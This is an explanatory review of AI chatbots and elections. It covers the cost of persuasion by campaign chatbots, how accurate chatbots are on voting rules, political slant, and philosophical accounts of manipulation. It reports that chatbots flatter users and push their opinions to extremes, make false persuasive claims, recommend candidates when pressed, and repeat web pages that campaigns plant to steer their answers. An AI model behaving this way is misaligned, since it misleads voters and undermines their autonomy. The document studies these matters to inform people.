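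Chen and colleagues made no such reduction for the chatbot, and the comparison depends on it. At the median answer of 14 per cent, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded person. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530. Some loss seems likely, because the Prolific participants engaged more readily with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but the headline figures are easy to quote without that caveat. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same figures, $48 to $75, from the journal version. These figures also count people who changed their minds about a policy. A vote for a candidate would probably cost more, because opinions of candidates are harder to change.

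The 2025 study found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but newer models have done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that they raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. For the minimum wage, the increases were 14 and 6 points, although the video figure came from the earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the participants. If this advantage lasts, being about twice as persuasive would halve chatbots' cost per persuaded person, but they would still be more expensive than advertising at $7.

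Reaching enough people is also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered payment, under 1 per cent (73) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people, spread across the country. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and using all of them would persuade about 5,500.

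### Do voters resist AI campaigners?

People say they dislike being canvassed by AI, though it is less clear that they would refuse to talk to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about. Each person then read a description of a campaign on the other side of that issue. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot to make contact, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade.

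In both countries, people rated contact by AI a little over half a point less acceptable than contact by a human on a seven-point scale. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Yet they were just as willing to have a conversation with an AI as with a human. In the UK, people who usually avoid talking about politics were comparatively more open to the AI. This gives some support to campaigners' common claim that chatbots can reach people who would never open the door to a canvasser.

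Participants were reacting to a description, and it is easier to say you would answer a text than to answer it. Still, the study suggests that a chatbot could damage a campaign's reputation, including among people who never reply. If so, the calculation at the start of this section leaves out this damage, and even slight annoyance among the 98 per cent of recipients who don't engage could cancel out a gain of 400 votes.

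Opponents can also attack the chatbot's credibility. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent (the plausible range is 16 to 40). People who read it wrote more and argued back more. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent.

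A party's own chatbot has this problem from the start, since voters know whose side it is on. But the warning only weakened persuasion. A 28 per cent cut would reduce the 400 votes in the example to 288, a much smaller change than higher or lower engagement would make.

### Did chatbots change votes in the 2026 midterms?

As of late November 2026, no published study had measured whether campaign chatbots changed votes in the midterms of 3 November. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which summarises a meeting of researchers held days before the vote, gives no estimate of votes won or lost. The researchers discussed how election officials cope with AI and how accurately chatbots answer voters' questions.

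CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million on close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Democrats won by a landslide, including two candidates whom such advertisements had shown mocking the victims of 9/11 and defacing a Bible. The advertisements didn't overcome the national mood, but we can't tell from the results whether they lost those candidates some votes. They also differ from chatbots, which can hold a conversation with a voter.

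Measuring the effect directly would be difficult because 400 votes per million people contacted is only 0.04 percentage points. Researchers could leave some voters off the contact list at random and compare the two groups after the election, but by the standard formula they would need about 25 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. It would be far easier to randomise among people who reply, giving some a persuasive chatbot and others one that only answers practical questions. Detecting an effect of 2 points (an initial 5 points, of which 40 per cent lasts) would then take about 10,000 people per group. A firm with 35,000 conversations has enough, provided most of those people later say how they voted.

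### Rules for campaigns

The United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections, as Bode and Groome note, and most states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI. North Dakota and California require this disclosure in the first message, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July 2026. AI phone calls are more restricted. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, decided that AI voices fall under the existing robocall law, so callers generally need consent.

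States can't go much further without conflicting with the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. A law that restricts speech because of its content has to serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. In 2024, California banned deceptive AI-generated material about candidates around elections. The maker of a video parodying Kamala Harris sued (*Kohls v. Bonta*), and a federal judge blocked the law, then struck it down in 2025. A ban on chatbots that persuade voters with true claims would presumably be even harder to defend. Disclosure rules have a better chance in court, but they may not protect voters much from persuasion. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was at first exactly as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

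The European Union regulates political advertising more heavily. Its regulation, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires each advertisement to carry a label and information on who paid, how much, and for which election. Campaigns may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not use sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions to profile them. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising. The regulation's definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means", which seems broad enough to include a party's chatbot. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, so a European campaign can't recruit people through Meta ads the way the cost study did.

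The EU's AI Act also lists as high-risk any system intended to influence an election or how people vote. The listing does not ban these systems, but it requires their developers to manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. These duties do not yet apply. The listing leaves out tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software that plans a canvassing route. It clearly covers a chatbot built to win votes for a party, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot that happens to influence a voter who asked it a question, because nobody intended it for that.

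## What happens when voters ask a general chatbot about politics?

People who research politics with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini seem to learn about as much as people who use a search engine, but the chatbots' answers about the details of how to vote are often wrong or incomplete. Experiments show that a chatbot with a deliberate bias can change its users' opinions, but there is much less evidence about whether the ordinary versions do.

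The main difficulty for campaigns is getting voters into a conversation, but voters start conversations with general chatbots themselves. No campaign has requested the chatbot's answer, so any influence comes from how a company built the model, which web pages it draws on and how the voter asks.

### How many voters ask

California's 2026 ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* retells how one voter uploaded his ballot to Claude, narrowed the candidates for governor to two with the chatbot's help, and finished the whole ballot in half an hour.

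In a survey cited in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election.

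Fewer people ask a chatbot how to vote. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5 per cent of voters had done so before the UK's local elections in May 2026. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their parliamentary election in October 2025.

Political use of chatbots looks much rarer in company records than in surveys. Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from late September 2026. *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that 0.51 per cent were about elections and voting, and 0.01 per cent (about 25 conversations) asked for a voting recommendation. The figures are compatible because surveys count people, while Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who has one chatbot conversation a day and asks about her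 ballot once a year would count as a "yes" in a survey, but only one of her 365 conversations would be about politics.

Neither figure includes people who read AI answers without opening a chatbot. About 60 per cent of Americans say they read the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism.

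### How accurate the answers are

Three organisations tested chatbots before the 2026 midterms. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports the results. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, posed as people drawn to election conspiracy theories. ISD asked six models how to vote in ten states and checked the answers against official sources.

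| Test | Questions | What counted as an error | Share of answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Candidates, polls, controversies and voting rules | For voting rules, outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% of answers on voting rules |
| Brennan Center | Election conspiracy theories, with repeated challenges to the answer | At least one factual error (bad citations counted separately) | 32.5% |
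| ISD | 15 questions per state on registering and voting, in English and Spanish | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete information | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish |

The results differ less than they seem to. More than half of the errors ISD found in English were incomplete answers, in which the main point was right but a voter could still miss a deadline or a required step. Only 12 per cent of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to the 13.9 per cent that Innovating for the Public Good found. It also judged that 5.9 per cent of answers on voting rules contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

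The Brennan Center counted any factual error, so a long answer with one wrong date counts the same as a short answer that is wrong throughout. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) gives the exact figures and reports that 34.7 per cent of the answers had problems with their citations. Yet every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory. Lawrence Norden, one of the Brennan Center's researchers, says in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to agree with a persistent user. When ISD asked leading questions about fraud, the models similarly refuted the false claim in 91 per cent of English answers and affirmed it in about 1 per cent.

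Chatbots do well on old conspiracy theories partly because journalists and officials have already written so much about them. They do worse on rules that changed recently. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file has five calendar days after the election to fix it. Five of the six models in ISD's test gave the old deadline of five business days. In 2026 the correct deadline fell on Sunday 8 November, and a voter who followed that answer could have waited until Tuesday.

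Accuracy also depends heavily on the product. In ISD's test, 89 per cent of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 61 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark. Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting in about a third of its answers, Microsoft's Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth.

Anthropic objected that Innovating for the Public Good did part of its testing through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. Some of Claude's safeguards may not work there. Meta made a similar complaint in 2024, when researchers found that more than half of the election answers from five models were inaccurate. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reports Meta's reply that the researchers had tested a model for developers,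 not the product voters use. The complaint is reasonable, and ISD lists the same limitation for five of the six models it tested. But Innovating for the Public Good reports that Claude's answers through the API were similar to those on the website.

ISD also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its error rates are probably higher than a national average would be. In an easier test, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in early 2026, down from error rates of about 7 to 8 per cent the previous autumn. The early 2026 round had only 402 answers, from ChatGPT and Google's AI in three states. The answers still left things out, and ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in nearly 90 per cent of cases.

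### Will a chatbot name a candidate?

In a test by NPR, most chatbots recommended candidates if the user persisted. NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and asked five chatbots for recommendations in New York races. All five declined at first. After two or three requests, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave the liberal and conservative personas lists of candidates who matched their stated views, but Gemini did not. This was a journalist's test with a handful of conversations, so it can't establish how often chatbots do this.

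It's debatable how bad this is. A Brennan Center researcher told NPR that chatbots shouldn't recommend candidates at all. But a voter who asks which candidate is closest to her on abortion has chosen the issue herself, and websites that match voters with parties have long answered the same kind of question. Erikson would keep such advice available but regulate its risks.

Before the 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested whether popular chatbots matched voters to the right parties and found that they recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. It warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice. Before the 2026 municipal elections, it found that chatbots recommended local parties less often than national ones, presumably because there is less about local parties on the web.

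### Political slant in the model

Most tests find that language models lean left. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) tested eight models with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. All eight scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian.

The score on each axis runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a model agrees with 90 per cent of the left-wing economic statements and rejects 10 per cent, a balance of +0.8. Suppose it also agrees with 20 per cent of the right-wing statements and rejects 80 per cent, a balance of −0.6. Subtracting the first balance from the second and halving the result gives a score of −0.7. The models in the study scored between −0.57 and −0.92.

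Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that critics doubt the test's validity. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can change the result, and the models had to agree or disagree with each statement, whereas a chatbot might give a voter a summary of both sides. Taking the test in French also moved one Gemini model to the right on the economic axis and towards authoritarianism on the social one. Not all chatbots lean left. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that, in tests of answers to news questions, the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from Grok mostly leaned right.

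A slant in a model's answers doesn't prove that its users' opinions have changed, so researchers have to measure those opinions directly. The slant can only influence people if it appears in answers to questions they actually ask, and most people who ask for a registration deadline will never see it. People who do see it may disagree, or may already hold the view.

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased chatbots could sway 299 American Democrats and Republicans. They randomly assigned people to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, then asked for their opinions on obscure political topics and had them divide a city's budget. People moved towards the chatbot's side even when it was the opposite of their own party's. But the researchers had instructed the models to be biased and had picked topics on which few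 people hold firm views, so the experiment doesn't establish that the milder slant of an ordinary chatbot influences users.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to ordinary use. It had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models that had no instruction to favour either. Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7 percentage points before the single conversation to 4.6 after it. This is the best evidence that a built-in slant could affect votes, but comparing the same people before and after is weaker than comparing them with a control group. The models are also several generations old.

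### Adaptation to the user

A chatbot can also lean towards whatever its user seems to believe. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT background statements typical of a Republican or a Democrat on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. The "Republican" got more answers about the economy and local matters, and the "Democrat" got more about democracy and global matters. Without any background statements, ChatGPT's answers were most similar to one set of the "Democrat" answers, which fits the evidence of a left-wing default. The audit was small and involved no real users.

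*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them too readily. Short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and made people more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect, but people preferred the sycophantic one and considered it unbiased. The change in opinions came mainly from the one-sided selection of facts, while the flattery made the conversation more enjoyable.

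Studies that report only an average change in opinion could miss this effect. If a chatbot moves liberals 3 points to the left and an equal number of conservatives 3 points to the right, the average change is zero, even though the two groups are now 6 points further apart.

Some voters know that chatbots may tell them what they want to hear. In NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*, a West Virginian who spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT calls the chatbot "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's view of the world, told NPR that knowing this isn't enough protection. He suggests asking questions without revealing one's own preference.

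### Which sources the chatbot uses

Most chatbots now search the web before they answer a political question, so their answers depend partly on what they find. In ISD's test, 60 per cent of the citations in answers to ordinary voting questions led to government websites. A model's choice of sources had no clear link with its accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but GPT-5.5 took 95 per cent of its citations from government websites and Gemini took 38 per cent. Chatbots did worse when they didn't search, since only about a third of the answers without any citation were complete.

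Campaigns have begun to write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. It works best when little else has been written about a subject, so candidates in small races are easy targets. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". The study by Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots tended to use less trustworthy websites when someone asked about an opponent's accusations against a candidate.

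New falsehoods can get through in the same way. In October 2026 a video accused a Texas Senate candidate of sexual misconduct. AFP's fact-checkers found that AI had probably altered it and that it resembled Russian disinformation. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked about the accusation, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries all repeated it. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, AFP asked again, and the tools cited the fact-checks. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an earlier test in which chatbots did well on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The risk is probably highest in the first day or two of a new story, and in the last week of a campaign a correction may come too late.

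No published experiment seems to have measured how planted pages affect chatbot users' opinions. The closest evidence is about search engines. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) randomly changed the order of search results about candidates and reported that this could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more. Most participants were judging candidates in a foreign election, so the reported effect is probably an upper limit. A chatbot might have more influence than a ranking because it gives the user one finished answer, or less because it usually mixes several sources.

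### Suggestions while people write

AI can influence political opinions without answering a political question. Email programs and word processors offer to complete a user's sentences, and those suggestions can favour one side.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

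Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this to politics in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Their opinions moved towards those in the AI assistant's suggestions, and most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference.

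The researchers also showed some people similar arguments as ordinary text, which influenced them less than the suggestions did, so new information can't be the whole explanation. People who accept a suggestion put the argument into their own essay and may then come to see it as their own view, though the experiments don't settle this. A warning might fail for the same reason, because people find it hard to separate the machine's words from their own once both are in the essay.

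The researchers built these assistants to push one side, and nobody has shown that a commercial writing tool does so consistently. The experiments also measured opinions right after the writing task. But writing tools reach people who never ask a chatbot about politics and so have no reason to watch for political influence.

### What voters gain

Luettgau and colleagues surveyed British voters about their chatbot use and also ran randomised experiments with 2,858 people. Some participants researched political issues with a chatbot, while others searched the web themselves. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. The result held across different issues, models and instructions to the chatbot.

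That can fit with the accuracy tests, because the experiments measured general political knowledge, for which a chatbot has plenty of material. A small error there matters little, but a wrong deadline in Arizona can keep someone from voting. Search engines are also an imperfect standard, since people find false claims there too. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that replacing search with chatbots must leave voters worse informed.

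Chatbots may help most in races that voters would otherwise know almost nothing about. Several people told NPR that they used chatbots for local races because their local newspapers had closed or shrunk. However, chatbots also have the fewest good sources on those races, and voters will rarely know enough to spot a mistake.

Chatbots are less helpful to voters who ask in Spanish. In ISD's test, 55 per cent of their answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71 per cent in English. When asked in Spanish whether people can vote by mail, the models gave a full answer only 42 per cent of the time.

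### Who can change the answers

The developer has the most direct control. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares the companies' rules but does not test how well they work. OpenAI and Google use vote counts from the Associated Press, and both work with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects official voting information. Anthropic first showed a banner with a link to that group's voter guide. In October 2026 it announced that Claude would soon give the official information in its answers. NPR reported that Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns Grok, published no election policy, and that Meta's policy doesn't mention its chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues add that the companies often make such arrangements ahead of general elections, which does little for primaries and local contests.

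An owner can also change a chatbot's politics without training a new model. Companies add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to each conversation, and they can rewrite them in minutes. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, a 2025 New York Times investigation, describes an example from July 2025. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low fertility rates.

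The newspaper also asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk could change the answers, but he had less control over the overall result. Outsiders could follow these changes because xAI, which made Grok, published the chatbot's system prompts. As Batista told NPR, companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so changes to either would be much harder to see.

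Governments can set conditions for AI developers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. If it breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem, it may have to pay to remove its system.

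The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't regulate the chatbot a voter uses at home. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody. The order's definition of neutrality is also contested. Its main example of an ideology to exclude is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it includes no comparable example from the right. According to The Present Age, an opinion newsletter critical of the administration, the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) went further in July 2026, proposing that companies which steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" might be committing consumer fraud. That would cover chatbots the public uses, and it would raise the same question of who decides what counts as ideological.

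A government can also affect chatbots' answers without dealing with the companies, because chatbots rely heavily on official websites. Norden says many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to federal pages on election security that the Trump administration had taken down. If an agency instead put false information on such a page, a chatbot that relies on official sources might well repeat it.

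## When does influence on opinion violate a person's autonomy?

On most philosophical accounts, influence violates a voter's autonomy when someone changes her mind by hiding something from her or by exploiting a weakness in her thinking. A good argument can change her mind without doing either. Whether a persuasive chatbot violates her autonomy depends largely on what the people behind it know and how they choose its arguments.

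Autonomy is the capacity to form and act on beliefs and aims that one recognizes, on reflection, as one's own. It can't require freedom from influence, since nobody forms opinions alone. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". Other people influence what an autonomous person thinks, but that person still treats their own reasons as decisive.

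### What counts as manipulation

Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator changes someone's beliefs, feelings or behaviour without her awareness, or in a way that stops her from becoming aware of it. Persuasion openly offers her reasons or incentives, and coercion removes every acceptable option but one, so in both cases she knows she is being influenced. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as fear or a common error of reasoning, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds exploitation to the definition.

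This account fits Cambridge Analytica well. The political consultancy claimed to use data about voters to "target their inner demons", and few people who saw its advertisements could have known why they were seeing them. The account fits less well with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists as ordinary examples of manipulation that are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to an open guilt trip has either been coerced or acted on bad reasons, and that the decision is still hers. This reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people normally call manipulation.

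Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Noggle uses the manipulator's own view of the ideals as the standard, so a person who passes on a falsehood she believes is not manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

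Shakespeare's Iago fits Noggle's account because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. A teenager who nags a parent into buying a phone doesn't fit, because the parent need not believe anything false. In 2025 Noggle replied that pressure also works by causing a mistake, because the person gives in against her own better judgment. The encyclopedia entry, which Noggle also wrote, leaves open whether this reply will convince people.

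Susser and colleagues offer a different counterexample. Someone plans to spend the evening drinking martinis, though she admits she shouldn't. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. Her beliefs are true and her decision is better by her own standards, yet she would probably feel manipulated if she found out why her friends posted the articles.

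Christiano (2022), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, focuses more on equality between citizens than on the manipulator's character. He describes a group sending messages that exploit flaws in people's reasoning, for a purpose those people would not support if they reasoned without the flaws. The messages may work on only a small fraction of recipients. It also matters that the recipients are not to blame for their vulnerability.

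Christiano explains who is vulnerable by imagining a society of employers and employees. Employers learn about law and politics at work, because their business depends on it, and they learn more from friends in the same position. Employees who simply follow orders learn little about law and politics at work, and their friends learn little too. Employers can therefore both pay for political messages and see through other people's, even though they are no cleverer than employees. Christiano calls this an inequality of informational power, and he thinks it violates citizens' right to an equal share of political power even if everyone has one vote.

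Christiano's account clearly covers wealthy donors who pay to send half-truths to poorly informed voters. It deals less well with an educated voter who lets a demagogue manipulate her. Christiano accepts that the demagogue may be doing wrong, but he does not count this as a threat to political equality because the voter could have avoided being manipulated. He calls his argument "extremely speculative", and it concerns targeted messages and recommendation systems, which, unlike chatbots, can't argue back.

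On a fourth account, manipulation doesn't require a plan to mislead. *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) defends an "indifference view". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method shows her any reasons to change. This fits a company that runs whichever message gets the most clicks. Christiano objects to a similar definition on the grounds that people can manipulate others with regret. A campaigner might much prefer to give voters good reasons, but expect that to fail and frighten them instead. He is surely manipulating them, even though he isn't indifferent to whether they have good reasons.

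### A chatbot with 37 claims

Suppose a party's chatbot, labelled as such, talks to a voter about a housing bill. In 15 minutes it makes 37 relevant claims, a density that the newest models reached in experiments, and she changes her mind. Six of the claims are false, which is roughly the average error rate in the 2025 persuasion experiments. She doesn't know which six, and checking all 37 would take her over an hour at two minutes each.

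None of these philosophers discusses this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| Version of the example | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Unequal power (Christiano) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign knows that some claims are false | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she couldn't reasonably have protected herself | Yes |
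| The campaign checked carefully and believes all 37 | No | No | No | No |
| The campaign never checked | Doubtful | No, if it believes the claims | Yes, if it welcomes the errors | Yes |
| All 37 are true, but the campaign uses so many to overwhelm her | Yes, if she can't tell that this is the method | Yes, if the campaign thinks they will mislead her | Yes, if she would otherwise have decided differently | Yes |
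| All 37 are true and chosen for relevance, but the chatbot poses as neutral | Yes | Yes, about who is speaking | Yes, if knowing the sponsor would have changed her decision | Not necessarily |

In the first two versions, the voter ends up with the same six false beliefs and a changed mind. The verdicts differ because all four accounts are based on the persuader's conduct. That makes sense for assigning blame, but it suggests that manipulation and damage to autonomy are not quite the same. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so manipulation does not take away their autonomy. One reply in the encyclopedia is that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the aims they have chosen. If that is right, even an honest mistake can reduce a voter's autonomy, so fixing the chatbot matters whether or not anyone has done wrong.

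Whether it is manipulative to persuade someone with 37 true claims depends partly on why a larger number of claims is more persuasive, which experiments haven't settled. If people are impressed by the length of the list and don't weigh the claims, a campaign that knowingly relies on this is exploiting a weakness. Researchers could test this by adding trivial true claims to a strong list. If the additions made the list more persuasive, the case for calling the tactic manipulation would be much stronger.

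Disclosure helps because a voter who knows that a party wants her vote can take that into account. This holds even if she remains just as likely to change her mind, since she might consider the source and still find the arguments good. But a label that only identifies the speaker as an AI doesn't reveal the party's aim, and no label shows which six claims are false. Klenk also argues that openness about how an algorithm works can itself be manipulative, and that his account explains why better than one based on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

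Consent matters more. If the voter asks for the strongest one-sided case for the bill, she can't complain that the chatbot left out the other side. The encyclopedia suggests that misdirection in a game may not be wrong, presumably because the players expect it. But the voter's consent covers only a biased selection of facts, not invented ones. On Christiano's account, her consent would also count for less if she had no better way to learn about the bill.

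Intent is the hardest condition to apply to AI. If a company trains a model on data about which replies change people's minds, the training makes persuasive replies more likely whether or not they are true, so the model can make false claims that nobody chose. According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Noggle's definition requires the influence to be intentional, so these false claims might not count as manipulation under it. Susser and colleagues also require the influence to be intentionally hidden. The same problem arises when a general chatbot gives slanted answers that its developer never planned.

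The encyclopedia describes several ways to resolve this problem. Philosophers could drop the requirement of intent, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or hold designers responsible if they did not take enough care to avoid manipulative methods. The last seems the most useful for judging a campaign or company, because outsiders can rarely prove what it intended but can check whether it tested its chatbot for false claims.

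### Trusting what one cannot check

The voter's inability to check 37 claims doesn't by itself show that she has lost her autonomy. Most people can't check what their doctor or the weather service tells them either. The philosopher John Hardwig called this reliance on experts epistemic dependence, and argued in 1985 that deferring to an expert is often more rational than working something out alone. A patient who tried to verify every study behind a prescription would probably end up with worse beliefs.

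Christiano makes a similar point about citizens, who have jobs and families and so can give politics only a little time. They must rely on friends, parties, unions and journalists. When Christiano takes a prescribed medicine, he acts on good information, although most of it is in his doctor's head. The test is whether the people he depends on are reliable.

Patients have some protection against bad medical advice. Doctors need a licence and can be sued, and patients can ask a second doctor or a relative who is a nurse. Good doctors also avoid exploiting a patient's ignorance. Christiano contrasts them with a seller who would profit from the most expensive treatment and knows that the patient is scared and in a hurry.

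Trust in a chatbot is more reasonable when it has a good record on the kind of question asked, when nobody behind it gains from a particular answer, and when users can find out about its mistakes. Asking a general chatbot how a parliament works meets these standards well. Asking about a registration deadline that changed last month is riskier, and asking a party's chatbot whether the party's bill is any good is riskier still. People may not adjust their trust this finely. A doctor doesn't normally advise on car repairs, but a chatbot will answer questions about recipes, tax and candidates in the same confident tone, even though its accuracy on recipes is weak evidence of its accuracy on candidates.

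The record can also go out of date. An independent test done in spring may reveal little about a chatbot if the company replaced the model in summer or has since rewritten its hidden instructions. Someone who relies on a chatbot therefore needs other sources, at least for important decisions. A voter who checks the chatbot's answer with a well-informed friend is in a stronger position than one who has no other source, even if both trust the chatbot equally.

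### When many people rely on a few models

Even if each person is right to trust a chatbot, the public as a whole can become less reliable. The Condorcet jury theorem, an old result in probability, explains how. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a correct answer, such as whether a dam is safe. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because the individual mistakes mostly cancel out.

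Now suppose everyone follows a chatbot that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each person has become more accurate, so each has good reason to use it. But when the chatbot is wrong, all 101 people are wrong, so the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. If just 20 people follow the chatbot and the others judge for themselves, the majority is right about 80 per cent of the time. If everyone follows one of three independent chatbots, each as accurate as the first and with an equal following, the figure is 78 per cent.

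The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest. Real voters already share many mistakes, because they read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, so their majority was never right 98 per cent of the time. Many political questions also depend on values and have no correct answer. Still, the example shows that checking each person's choice separately isn't enough. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue more generally that objections to AI influence, including objections to manipulation, are stronger when they concern the structure of society rather than dealings between one influencer and one target.

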